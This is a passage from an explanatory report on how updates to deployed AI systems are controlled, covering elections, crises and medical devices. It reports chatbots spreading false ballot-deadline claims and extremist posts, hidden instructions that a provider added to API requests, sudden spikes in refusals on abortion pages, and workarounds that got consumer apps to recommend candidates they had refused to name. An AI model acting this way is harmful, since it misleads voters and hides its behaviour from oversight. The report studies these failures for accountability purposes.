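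The researchers also asked models about the candidates' traits, such as which candidate was the most trustworthy. They compared answers from the two weeks up to Harris's nomination with those from the fourteen weeks after it. Biden's scores fell on nearly every trait. His share of "likable" and "compassionate" went mostly to Harris, while his share of "competent" and "trustworthy" went mostly to Trump. These averages mix models that could search the web with models that could not, so they are little evidence of whether a developer had changed anything.

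Cen and colleagues collected all of this data through APIs rather than from the chatbots that most voters use. Those chatbots limited the number of questions per user and adapted their answers to past conversations, and avoiding this would have meant opening new accounts every day. The researchers did not measure whether any shift affected a reader's opinion or vote.

### Corrections that voters needed

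In two other cases, a chatbot was not changed soon enough. After Biden withdrew on July 21, 2024, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, told users that the ballot deadline had already passed in nine states, which would have prevented the Democrats from putting a new candidate on the ballot there. The deadline had not passed in any of those states.

Five secretaries of state, led by Minnesota's, complained to Musk in an open letter on August 5. They wrote that Grok had repeated the claim for more than a week, until it was corrected on July 31. Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, but other people saw its answers in posts on X. The company later had Grok direct people with election questions to Vote.gov, a federal website.

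The correction took about ten days in midsummer. The same delay in late October would have lasted through most of early voting in many states, and a freeze that didn't allow corrections would have made it longer.

Microsoft's chatbot improved more slowly. In autumn 2023, the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch tested Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, on elections in Switzerland and two German states. About a third of the answers contained factual errors. AlgorithmWatch later found that its reports had led to better safeguards in Copilot. This is AlgorithmWatch's account of its own influence, but it fits the Grok case, where outsiders also noticed the problem and pressed for a fix.

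### What companies promised for the 2026 midterms

Surveys of how many Americans asked AI about the midterms of November 3, 2026 range from 8% to 40%, depending on the question, according to a Princeton University team in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In October, the Pew Research Center put the share who used chatbots for election information at 8%. Most of them wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*. The 8% figure may leave out people who only read the AI summary above their search results, and 65% of Americans say they see such summaries at least sometimes.

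*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared the three companies' published election plans in June. OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to the nonprofit Democracy Works for voting information. OpenAI planned to include the data in ChatGPT's answers, while Anthropic chose a banner that links to the nonprofit's site and warns that Claude's information may be out of date. Google emphasized links to official sources.

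The plans also covered deceptive images, influence campaigns and, at OpenAI and Anthropic, political bias. Meta's statement covered advertising and labels for AI-made content but did not mention safeguards for its own chatbot. Microsoft had apparently not updated its commitments from the previous election cycle, and xAI, Grok's developer, had no clear election policy.

OpenAI's plan contains no freeze and no promise to announce model changes, and Bernard's comparison records no such promise from any other company. OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to learn from partners, update our safeguards, and adapt". However, it did announce some features months ahead, saying that voting information and live vote counts would arrive in the fall.

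### What changed between August and election day

Companies announced most of the changes below themselves. There are two exceptions. The Washington Post found the change in Claude's sources, and *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) relayed the finding. *AI Chatbots Won't Tell You How to Vote* (Novak, 2026) reported the odd answer in Google's AI Mode.

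| Date in 2026 | Product | Change | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | ChatGPT | Retuned GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chat, under the same name | Model |
| September | Google | Connection to Democracy Works announced | Data source |
| October 7 | ChatGPT | Users begin moving to GPT-6 | Model |
| October 20 (notice) | ChatGPT | Democracy Works voting data live across the US | Data source |
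| October 20 (notice) | ChatGPT | Cartoon-style pictures for requests showing election interference | Image safeguard |
| By October 29 | Google AI Mode | No direct answer to who won in 2020 | Unknown |
| By October 30 | Claude | Frequent links to the Ballot Brief, a voter guide built with AI | Search sources |
| November 3, after polls close | ChatGPT | Live vote counts from the Associated Press | Data source |

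ChatGPT began moving to GPT-6 on the day early voting opened in Arizona, so at least one major chatbot changed its main model during voting. Two weeks later, OpenAI's API already offered another model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

The image rule applies to requests for pictures that show election interference or might discourage people from voting. Someone who asks for a photograph of a burning ballot box, for example, should now get an obvious illustration. OpenAI reasoned that people are less likely to mistake a drawing for evidence, and that the rule still leaves room for satire. The notice appeared two weeks before election day and described the change to users, but it did not include the date the rule took effect, which Abraham and Bucknall's stricter test requires.

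The change in Claude's sources is different because Anthropic may not have caused it. In the Washington Post's first round of tests, Claude relied on established voter guides from nonprofits. In the second, it often linked to the Ballot Brief, a site one man runs and designed to influence chatbots' answers about the election. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Anthropic might have updated the model or its search tool between the rounds, or the site might have risen in the search results, which would have changed Claude's answers even under a complete freeze.

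States United found that fewer than half of nearly 1,000 answers collected from ChatGPT and Google in late 2025 and early 2026 directed voters to their state's official election website.

A problem with Google's AI Mode came to light in the last week of October. When some people asked who had won the 2020 presidential election, it referred them to the Federal Election Commission's reports instead of naming Joe Biden. Google said that its Gemini app gave a fuller answer and that the company was fixing AI Mode. It is unclear whether a recent update caused the fault or people had only just noticed it. With less than a week left before the election, fixing the answer was clearly better than leaving it as it was.

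### Hidden instructions in Grok

On October 21, Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in each of 479 races. The researchers used the models' APIs with web search on. The Bot Mutiny's summary, *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), quotes the rest of the prompt: "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding."

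The headline of IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) gives the result as a share of races, but the figure leaves out refusals and other candidates. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report, lists the counts from Convovo's public data. Each model answered every question three times.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
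| Named a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Party it favored | Democrats, 1,082 | Republicans, 952 |
| Share of two-party picks | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| Share of all answers | 75.3% | 66.2% |

The models favored opposite parties even in safe seats. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

Much of Grok's behavior seems to depend on web search. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. Convovo also ran the races with search off and the candidates' names and parties in the prompt. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because that test changed two things, it cannot isolate the effect of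 search. In another 30 cases without web access, Grok refused 27 times, according to a French report, Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). A company could plausibly change a model's recommendations in hundreds of races by altering which sites its search tool favors, without changing the model's weights.

Begeek also reports that the researchers found extra, invisible instructions in some requests to Grok. This matters more than the party split to anyone tracking updates. A programmer who uses an API usually assumes that the model receives little beyond the programmer's own prompt. If the provider adds text to some requests, two customers who send the same question to "Grok 4.7" on the same day may be using different deployed systems. The provider could also change that text the day before an election.

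Hidden instructions can be as routine as the current date or directions for using a search tool, so their presence does not show that they favored Republicans. But outsiders cannot judge how the instructions affect an answer without reading them, or tell when they have changed. A public log of system prompts would let them do both.

SpaceXAI, as Grok's developer is now called, did not comment in time for the first news report. OpenAI objected that the test used its API with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and so did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The objection has some merit, since both companies' consumer apps refused the same question. But according to Сизов, Parikh said that simple workarounds later got the apps to make recommendations that largely matched the API's. Voters also use the API indirectly, through products that other companies build on it.

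Convovo's main test took place on a single day, so it cannot show whether either model had become more partisan during the campaign.

### Answers inside people's own accounts

The Princeton team avoided OpenAI's objection by testing ChatGPT itself. Between October 31 and November 3, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT political questions through their own accounts. It asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not shown which answers had used memory, then rated the answers from −3 (favoring Democrats) to +3 (favoring Republicans).

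The researchers asked twice under each setting, which let them subtract the ordinary variation between answers. The remaining difference was small, about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers leaned slightly toward the user's own party. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright endorsement, both with memory on.

The two settings differed on the same days, and this difference did not require an update. As ChatGPT accumulates information about a user, its political answers to that person can drift even if OpenAI changes nothing. An API test with no user history would not detect this drift.

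The audit took place more than three weeks after ChatGPT's users began moving to GPT-6, so it offers no comparison with the model they had before. Two continuous projects are better placed to provide that comparison. Researchers at MIT, including one of Cen's co-authors, built one of them, the LLM Election Observatory, which put a fixed set of questions to several AI systems every few days before the midterms (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). The Princeton team cites the Observatory as an example of an audit that does not capture how people really use chatbots.

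The other project, Voting Monitor, puts questions every day to the most-used model behind the free version of each of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* (2026) reports nearly 275,000 answers by early November. When all four got the same question, they did not agree on a candidate in 42% of cases, so a voter's choice of chatbot could matter more than a mild update to any one of them. If the project's daily records go back before October 7, they could show whether ChatGPT's picks changed when its users got GPT-6.

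## Does a crisis call for faster updates or fewer?

In a war, an attack, a disaster or an epidemic, what a model learned in training can stop being true within hours. Developers then have a reason to update a deployed system quickly, because its old knowledge misleads people. But a change made in an afternoon gets less testing than usual, and it reaches people just as they are asking about the emergency. Models other than chatbots can also become outdated in a crisis. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, one US hospital switched off a sepsis-warning model because the hospital's patients had changed too much for the alerts to be useful.

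### Chatbots that had not heard the news

On Saturday, January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity why this had happened. WIRED used the free default versions of the three chatbots because most people use those, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also rejected the premise and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, points out that Claude and Gemini did not make the mistake.

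WIRED blamed the errors on old training data, which for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had failed to start a search on the Saturday. Two answers on two dates are weak evidence, and OpenAI could have adjusted its search rules in between. But no model could have learned from its training about a raid that had happened hours earlier, so the chatbots that answered correctly must have found the news some other way.

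Routing may also have affected Perplexity's answer. A spokesperson told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing on it. Such a rule may work well on ordinary days but misfire when a real event sounds made up.

None of this required new weights. The missing step was a web search, and a developer can decide long before a crisis that questions about recent events should always trigger one. Companies hold back because searches cost money and slow down answers. If they don't want to pay for more searching all year, they could build and test a setting in advance that makes a chatbot search more readily, then switch it on when a crisis begins.

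Searching more also causes errors. In July 2025, Grok 4 gave bad answers when people asked for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme. xAI fixed this by editing the system prompt, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). In the first hours of an attack, the web is full of rumors, and a chatbot that searches every time will repeat some of them.

### Two faulty changes to Grok

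The meme came from one of two failures caused by badly checked changes. xAI did not present either change as an emergency response, but an emergency fix would reach users just as fast.

The first change took effect on May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Somebody altered the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorized in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Users on X noticed Grok bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, such as one about why enterprise software is hard to replace. The subject was already politically charged because the US government had resettled a group of white South Africans days before.

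xAI did not say who had made the change, what the new text was or when the company removed it. It posted the statement a day later and described the incident as having happened "yesterday", so the fault probably lasted about a day or less. The company admitted that the change had bypassed its review process and promised three things:

- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change;
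- to add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review;
- to set up a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than eight weeks later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that supplies instructions to the same bot. The update accidentally restored a set of old instructions, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). These told Grok to "tell it like it is", not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of a post and to reply like a human. Grok began to echo extremist users. It praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

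The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at around 3 p.m. on July 8. The fault had run overnight before xAI's staff saw bad replies that morning, so the round-the-clock team promised in May either was not yet working or missed the problem. At least three more hours then passed before the shutdown. The company thanked X's users for helping it identify problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

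To find the cause, xAI's engineers removed instructions and watched how the replies changed. The company then deleted the old code, restructured the system "to prevent further abuse" and said it was publishing the new prompt.

Outsiders could not easily check this explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had made another change only days earlier, over the July 4 weekend, when it told Grok in its public instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Both changes could have contributed. By July, xAI had the public prompt history it had promised in May, but the line it blamed, about offending politically correct people, never appeared in that history on GitHub, according to Willison in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Staff copied prompts there by hand, and Willison recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically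 when it goes live.

The record seems to have lapsed since then. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI with regularly releasing its full prompts, including the text that the company adds to requests made through its API. But in September 2026, the GitHub page of the renamed company, SpaceXAI, showed no updates to the prompt collection since November 18, 2025. The company had updated other projects on the page that September. It had also released at least one new model by then, Grok 4.6, according to the news page of xAI (2026). A new model could run on an old prompt, but it is hard to believe that a product that changes this often went ten months without a prompt edit. The researchers who noticed hidden instructions in some requests to Grok before the midterms therefore had no current public copy of the prompts to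 compare them with.

### Refusals about Israel and abortion

AI Watchman, the monitoring project that Metaxa and Engler describe, tracks refusals, which are a different kind of failure. A developer under political pressure can cause many refusals with one hurried edit to a filter.

For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) combined 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects with 20 that are heavily censored in China. They chose 3,121 Wikipedia pages for these 421 topics and kept one fixed version of each, so that later edits could not affect the results. About every two weeks, a program sent every page to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, preceded by the words "repeat after me".

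The program counts an answer as a refusal if it contains an error code or a phrase from a list, such as "I can't repeat". If a GPT model rejects a page as too long, the program retries with the first 19,000 characters. A topic's refusal rate is the share of its pages that the model refuses. In September 2025, the overall rate was 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5.

Repeating a text requires no knowledge of the subject, so ignorance can't explain a refusal. However, few people use a chatbot this way, and counting refusals misses evasions. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan. By April, it instead produced a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". The program would record this change as an improvement because DeepSeek no longer refused.

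The two suspected changes involved only a few pages each. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, or about four more refusals, since the researchers picked at most ten pages per topic. GPT-5 and OpenAI's separate safety classifier showed no such rise. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20% because of refusals on two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-4.1's rate on abortion reached 30% a week later.

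With hundreds of topics and one request per page in each round, some jumps in refusals will occur by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated several of the abortion prompts 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating the text in the other 12. An unrelated page, "Skilled worker", drew no refusals. The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion probably increased. They describe no such check for the Israel pages, so the evidence there is weaker.

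Even the abortion check leaves a gap, because it measured GPT-4.1's behavior only after the rise. For example, GPT-4.1 had not refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular rounds, but refused it 75 times out of 100 in the check. The model may have changed, but even with a 75% refusal rate, it would answer a single request one time in four. The lack of refusals in the earlier rounds is therefore weak evidence that the model used to answer reliably.

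It is unknown what caused either change or whether anyone at OpenAI intended them. OpenAI announced no policy change. GPT-5's refusals cited "detailed medical instructions or dosages", which would fit either a stricter medical filter or a reaction to the Texas bill. Repeating the requests to measure the variation would help, but one GPT-5 round already cost $150 to $210, and Dai and colleagues estimate that the repeats could raise costs a hundredfold. OpenAI could answer much of the question by checking its records for those weeks.

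### What EU law can require in a crisis

A government may also want a chatbot changed in an emergency. The European Union has a legal tool for this in Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms. Lawmakers added the article in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach*. The article applies to the very large platforms and search engines that face the Act's strictest rules.

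A crisis, in the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, means extraordinary circumstances that lead to "a serious threat to public security or public health" in the EU or a significant part of it. On the recommendation of a board of national regulators, the European Commission can then require a company to do three things:

1. Assess whether and how its service contributes to the threat.
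2. Identify and apply measures to prevent or limit that contribution.
3. Report to the Commission on what it did and what effect this had.

When choosing measures, the company must weigh the gravity of the threat and the urgency of acting against the rights of everyone affected, according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. This matters for chatbots because the quickest measure is often a filter that blocks a whole subject, which would also keep safety information from people who need it.

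The Act separately provides for voluntary crisis protocols. In November 2025, the Commission was preparing one for major incidents of information manipulation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in the strictest tier of the EU's digital safety rules. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and gave OpenAI four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*), so the obligations begin in January 2027.

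They may not cover all of ChatGPT. The designation rests on its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The Maduro case is hard to classify for this reason. If ChatGPT denies that an attack happened because it didn't search, OpenAI could argue that the answer came from outside the regulated service, even though the failure to search caused the error.

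### A procedure for emergency changes

Suppose a chemical plant explodes at noon and the police close a road that a chatbot has been recommending to people who want to leave town. The developer wants to change the system prompt so that the chatbot searches the official emergency page whenever someone asks about the town, and never gives a route from memory. Waiting for a normal two-week review would be dangerous, but so would letting any employee edit the prompt immediately.

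The developer should name an approver for such cases in advance, with a deputy for nights and weekends. The engineer who writes the instruction should not approve it. The software that deploys prompts should reject any change the approver has not approved, since a written policy did not stop the change to Grok in May 2025.

The instruction needs at least a test lasting a few minutes before it goes live. Besides questions about the explosion, the test should include conversations about unrelated subjects, where Grok's failure in May appeared, and extremist posts, because its July failure appeared in replies to them. It should also include neutral questions that the chatbot ought to answer. Sixty varied questions would have about a 95% chance of exposing a fault that affects one answer in twenty (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Borderline questions should each be asked several times. Five requests would miss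 a refusal like the one on "Anti-abortion movements" only about once in a thousand times.

The change should also expire, perhaps after 72 hours, unless it passes the normal review. By then the road may have reopened, and a forgotten instruction can cause harm later. xAI's July failure began when an update restored leftover instructions, so the developer should delete expired text instead of just switching it off.

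Rolling back an update is harder in a crisis because the previous version may also be unsafe. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it could safely return to the previous one. In the chemical accident, the previous version sends people down a closed road. The developer therefore needs an alternative to both versions, such as a short message that links to the emergency services and gives no route. The approver should decide in advance which signs will trigger the switch, and engineers should look for the cause afterward. xAI kept its bot running for hours after staff had seen the first bad replies, and disabling it did not remove what it had already posted.

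Within a few days, the developer should publish what it changed. To meet Abraham and Bucknall's stricter test, the notice must name the version and the date. In an emergency, it should also give the hour. The notice should include the exact wording, the reason, the test results and the time the change ended. The developer can withhold, for a stated period, any details that would help an attacker. The software should write this record as each change goes live, because a person copying prompts by hand during a crisis will leave some out.

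## How are changes controlled when AI is used in clinical care?

A chatbot developer can change its product and explain the change afterward, but the maker of a medical device often has to get permission first. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a device after reviewing evidence about one version of it. If the maker later retrains the model inside, that evidence is about a version that hospitals no longer use. The maker therefore generally has to submit a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

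The first AI models the FDA authorized were typically "locked", meaning they give the same output for the same input until the maker replaces them. Locking keeps the original evidence valid, but it also preserves mistakes. If a maker discovers that its software misses skin cancers in patients with darker skin, it has to retrain the model, test it and apply again while clinics keep using the weaker version.

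In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan together with its device. The plan describes future changes that would normally need a new application, and if FDA authorizes it, the maker can carry them out without one. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), FDA recommended that a plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The current edition, which FDA reissued under the same title in August 2025, keeps the same three parts.

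Most of the guidance is advice, but the maker must follow an authorized plan. If the maker departs from it, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and FDA can go to court to have it seized or its sale stopped. A plan may cover updates that software installs by itself, but according to Healthcare Dive, FDA had not authorized any self-adapting AI device by late 2024.

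### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that monitors a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level and sounds an alarm when the patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change. In this case, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of unstable patients that the software catches, may not drop by more than a fixed margin. The maker must also say how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or a program will install the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Makers can't use a plan to change what the device is for, and FDA advises them to include only a few specific changes that they can test.

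The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The maker sets the pass marks in advance. If the new model fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker has to record the failure and withhold the update.

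The FDA leaves the numbers in its example blank, but those numbers determine how much work a plan involves. Suppose the original software catches 80% of unstable patients and the plan allows a loss of five percentage points. The maker tests the new version on 50 unstable patients, and it catches 40, or 80%. The new version still doesn't pass, because with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 91%, and the true rate could be well below the 75% minimum. With about 250 unstable patients, the interval shrinks to five points on either side. If one patient in 20 becomes unstable, the maker needs the records of about 5,000 patients to test a single update, and few hospitals could repeat that test on their own.

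FDA also wants the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could add up. For example, if three updates each lowered sensitivity by three percentage points, it would fall from 80% to 71%, even though each update would pass a five-point limit measured against the previous version. Measured against the original, the second update would fail because sensitivity would have dropped six points, to 74%.

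The *impact assessment* compares the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. For example, a retrained alarm and support for a new brand of blood-pressure sensor might each pass separately but cause problems together.

FDA then supposes that the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, which the old one couldn't do. Although this is an obvious improvement, the maker has to file a new application before advertising it, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A plan speeds up only the changes that the maker foresaw. It therefore suits a single-purpose alarm much better than a language model, whose developers often learn what a new version can do after they have trained it.

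### What users learn about an update

The FDA recommends that the device's label mention machine learning and the plan, and warn that updates may change the device's performance, its inputs or how to use it. After an update, the label should describe what changed, the data behind the change and how well the device now performs. It should also explain how users will be told about updates, for example through a version history. The public summary of the authorization should outline the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, though the maker may leave out trade secrets.

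An update released this way would easily meet Abraham and Bucknall's stricter test for disclosure if the version history included dates. It also gives users a measurement of how well the new version works, which almost no chatbot changelog does. However, the nurse who hears the alarm may not read the label, even if the hospital's device manager does.

Some other protections appear in the guidance only as questions for makers to consider. FDA asks whether a hospital can read the new label before installing an update, whether it can decline the update, and whether the screen shows which version produced a result. If old patient data can be run through the new model, FDA asks whether patients will be told that their result would now be different. It also asks whether the maker has criteria for a rollback, "if applicable". A maker could answer no to several of these questions and still obtain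 authorization.

### The EU and the UK

Most makers of AI devices in the EU deal with a notified body, an independent organization that certifies products, rather than directly with a government regulator. Both EU and UK rules require makers to notify this body of "substantial" and "significant" changes, according to Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023). The law firm points out that when a model trains continuously, its maker can't easily tell when a change has become significant.

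The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk AI and has its own rule on planned changes. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after its release is not a "substantial modification" if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the American plan, but it only removes the need for a new assessment under the AI Act. The device rules apply separately, so a maker could still have to notify its certifier of the same change. The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revisions to the device rules that include a form of predetermined change control plan.

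UK law does not yet formally provide for predetermined change control plans, although the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports them. MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* presents five guiding principles that the agency agreed with FDA and Health Canada. The NHS, the UK's public health service, expects upcoming changes to the device rules to include these plans. On May 8, 2026, MHRA published proposals for new rules that would bring Great Britain closer to EU standards, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026). Until the law changes, even a small update may trigger a reassessment.

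At an MHRA workshop in February 2026, regulators, clinicians and developers tested a draft flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports the participants' views, which are not the agency's policy. Participants agreed that extending a tool from adults to children would probably require a reassessment, and most thought the same of extending one from professional to public use. They could not agree on what to do when a maker had originally claimed that its tool was for "all patients", since almost no group would then count as a new population.

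The size of a technical change was a poor guide to its risk. A shifted decimal point on the screen is trivial to program but could lead to a tenfold dosing error. Participants also felt that a maker should not be able to put a change in a plan if it cannot monitor the effects. Like FDA, they worried about small updates adding up, but they had not agreed on when a much-updated product becomes a new one.

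According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an international regulators' forum has since issued guidance on change control plans for software, meant to make national rules more alike.

### A fixed model among changing patients

A locked model can still fail if the patients change. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. The alert came from Epic, which supplies the hospital's electronic records. Epic's model calculates a risk score from data such as vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, which caused spurious alerts.

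Alerts also increased outside Michigan. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after COVID-19 patients began arriving. Daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Some of the extra alerts were probably correct. Hospitals had canceled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and severe COVID-19 can lead to sepsis. But staff had no quick way to tell which alerts were correct, at a time when they were least able to check them all.

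The inputs to Epic's model had changed, which Finlayson and colleagues call dataset shift. None of the monitoring methods that detect silent updates would have caught this, because the model would still have given the same outputs for the same inputs. A hospital has to watch its own alerts and patients to notice the shift. FDA mentions a shift in the data as one possible trigger for retraining, and a plan can allow for versions that differ between hospitals. But in the first weeks of the pandemic, no maker would have had enough records of COVID-19 patients to retrain a model on them.

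Switching the model off was therefore the sensible choice, and Michigan could do so because its staff could still look for sepsis without it. But participants in the MHRA's workshop warned that hospitals may struggle to go back to working without AI once their staffing and routines depend on it.

The Epic model had problems before the pandemic, too. Another team that included Michigan researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The model produced alerts in 18% of stays, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Freezing the model for safety in 2019 would have left these errors in place.

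### An update that finds more cases and gives worse alerts

Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis model on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. An update raises the model's sensitivity from 80% to 84% but lowers its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, from 90% to 84%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis who get an alert | 40 | 42 |
| Patients with sepsis who do not | 10 | 8 |
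| False alarms | 95 | 152 |
| All alerts | 135 | 194 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 22% |

The maker could truthfully advertise the new version as better at finding sepsis. It finds two more cases but raises 57 more false alarms, about 28 for each extra case. The change might still be worthwhile, since untreated sepsis can kill and a nurse can often dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. Whether it is depends on the ward and on how many other alarms the nurse hears in a shift.

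The benefit also depends on whether staff keep responding to alerts. Suppose they acted on 90% of alerts before the update, so that 36 of the patients with sepsis got prompt attention. If the additional false alarms lower the response rate to 80%, only about 34 will get it, even though the new model is more sensitive. The update helps fewer patients than the old version if the response rate falls below 86%.

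Staff who do not know about the update can also overtreat patients. A doctor who has learned over several months that about three in ten alerts are right may keep responding as if that were still true, and give antibiotics to patients who don't need them. If staff are told that the figure is now closer to two in ten, they can change how they respond, perhaps by ordering a confirming test more often, although the alerts themselves will be no more accurate.

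An authorized plan that tests only sensitivity would allow an update that improves sensitivity but causes too many false alarms. To stop that update, the plan's acceptance criteria would also have to cover false alarms. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will check that a gain in sensitivity doesn't come with an unacceptable loss of specificity.

Averages hide another difficulty, because an update can fix some mistakes and introduce others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They measured the compatibility of an update as

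cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In the sepsis example, the old version classifies 895 patients correctly, including 40 with sepsis whom it flags and 855 without sepsis whom it doesn't. The new version classifies 840 correctly. If 820 patients are in both groups, the compatibility is 820 ÷ 895, or 0.92. The new version gets the other 75 of the 895 wrong. If two of those 75 have sepsis, the net gain of two cases means that the new version catches four cases the old one missed and misses two the old one caught.

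Those two patients may be in the most danger, because the staff have learned from experience that the model is reliable in cases like theirs. Bansal and colleagues tested this effect with a game in which online workers decided whether to accept a program's recommendations. The players gradually learned when the program tended to be wrong. Partway through, the researchers replaced it with a more accurate program that made mistakes in different situations, and the players and the program together did worse than they would have without the update. Nurses may react differently, because they have more at stake and more knowledge of their own to check an alert against.

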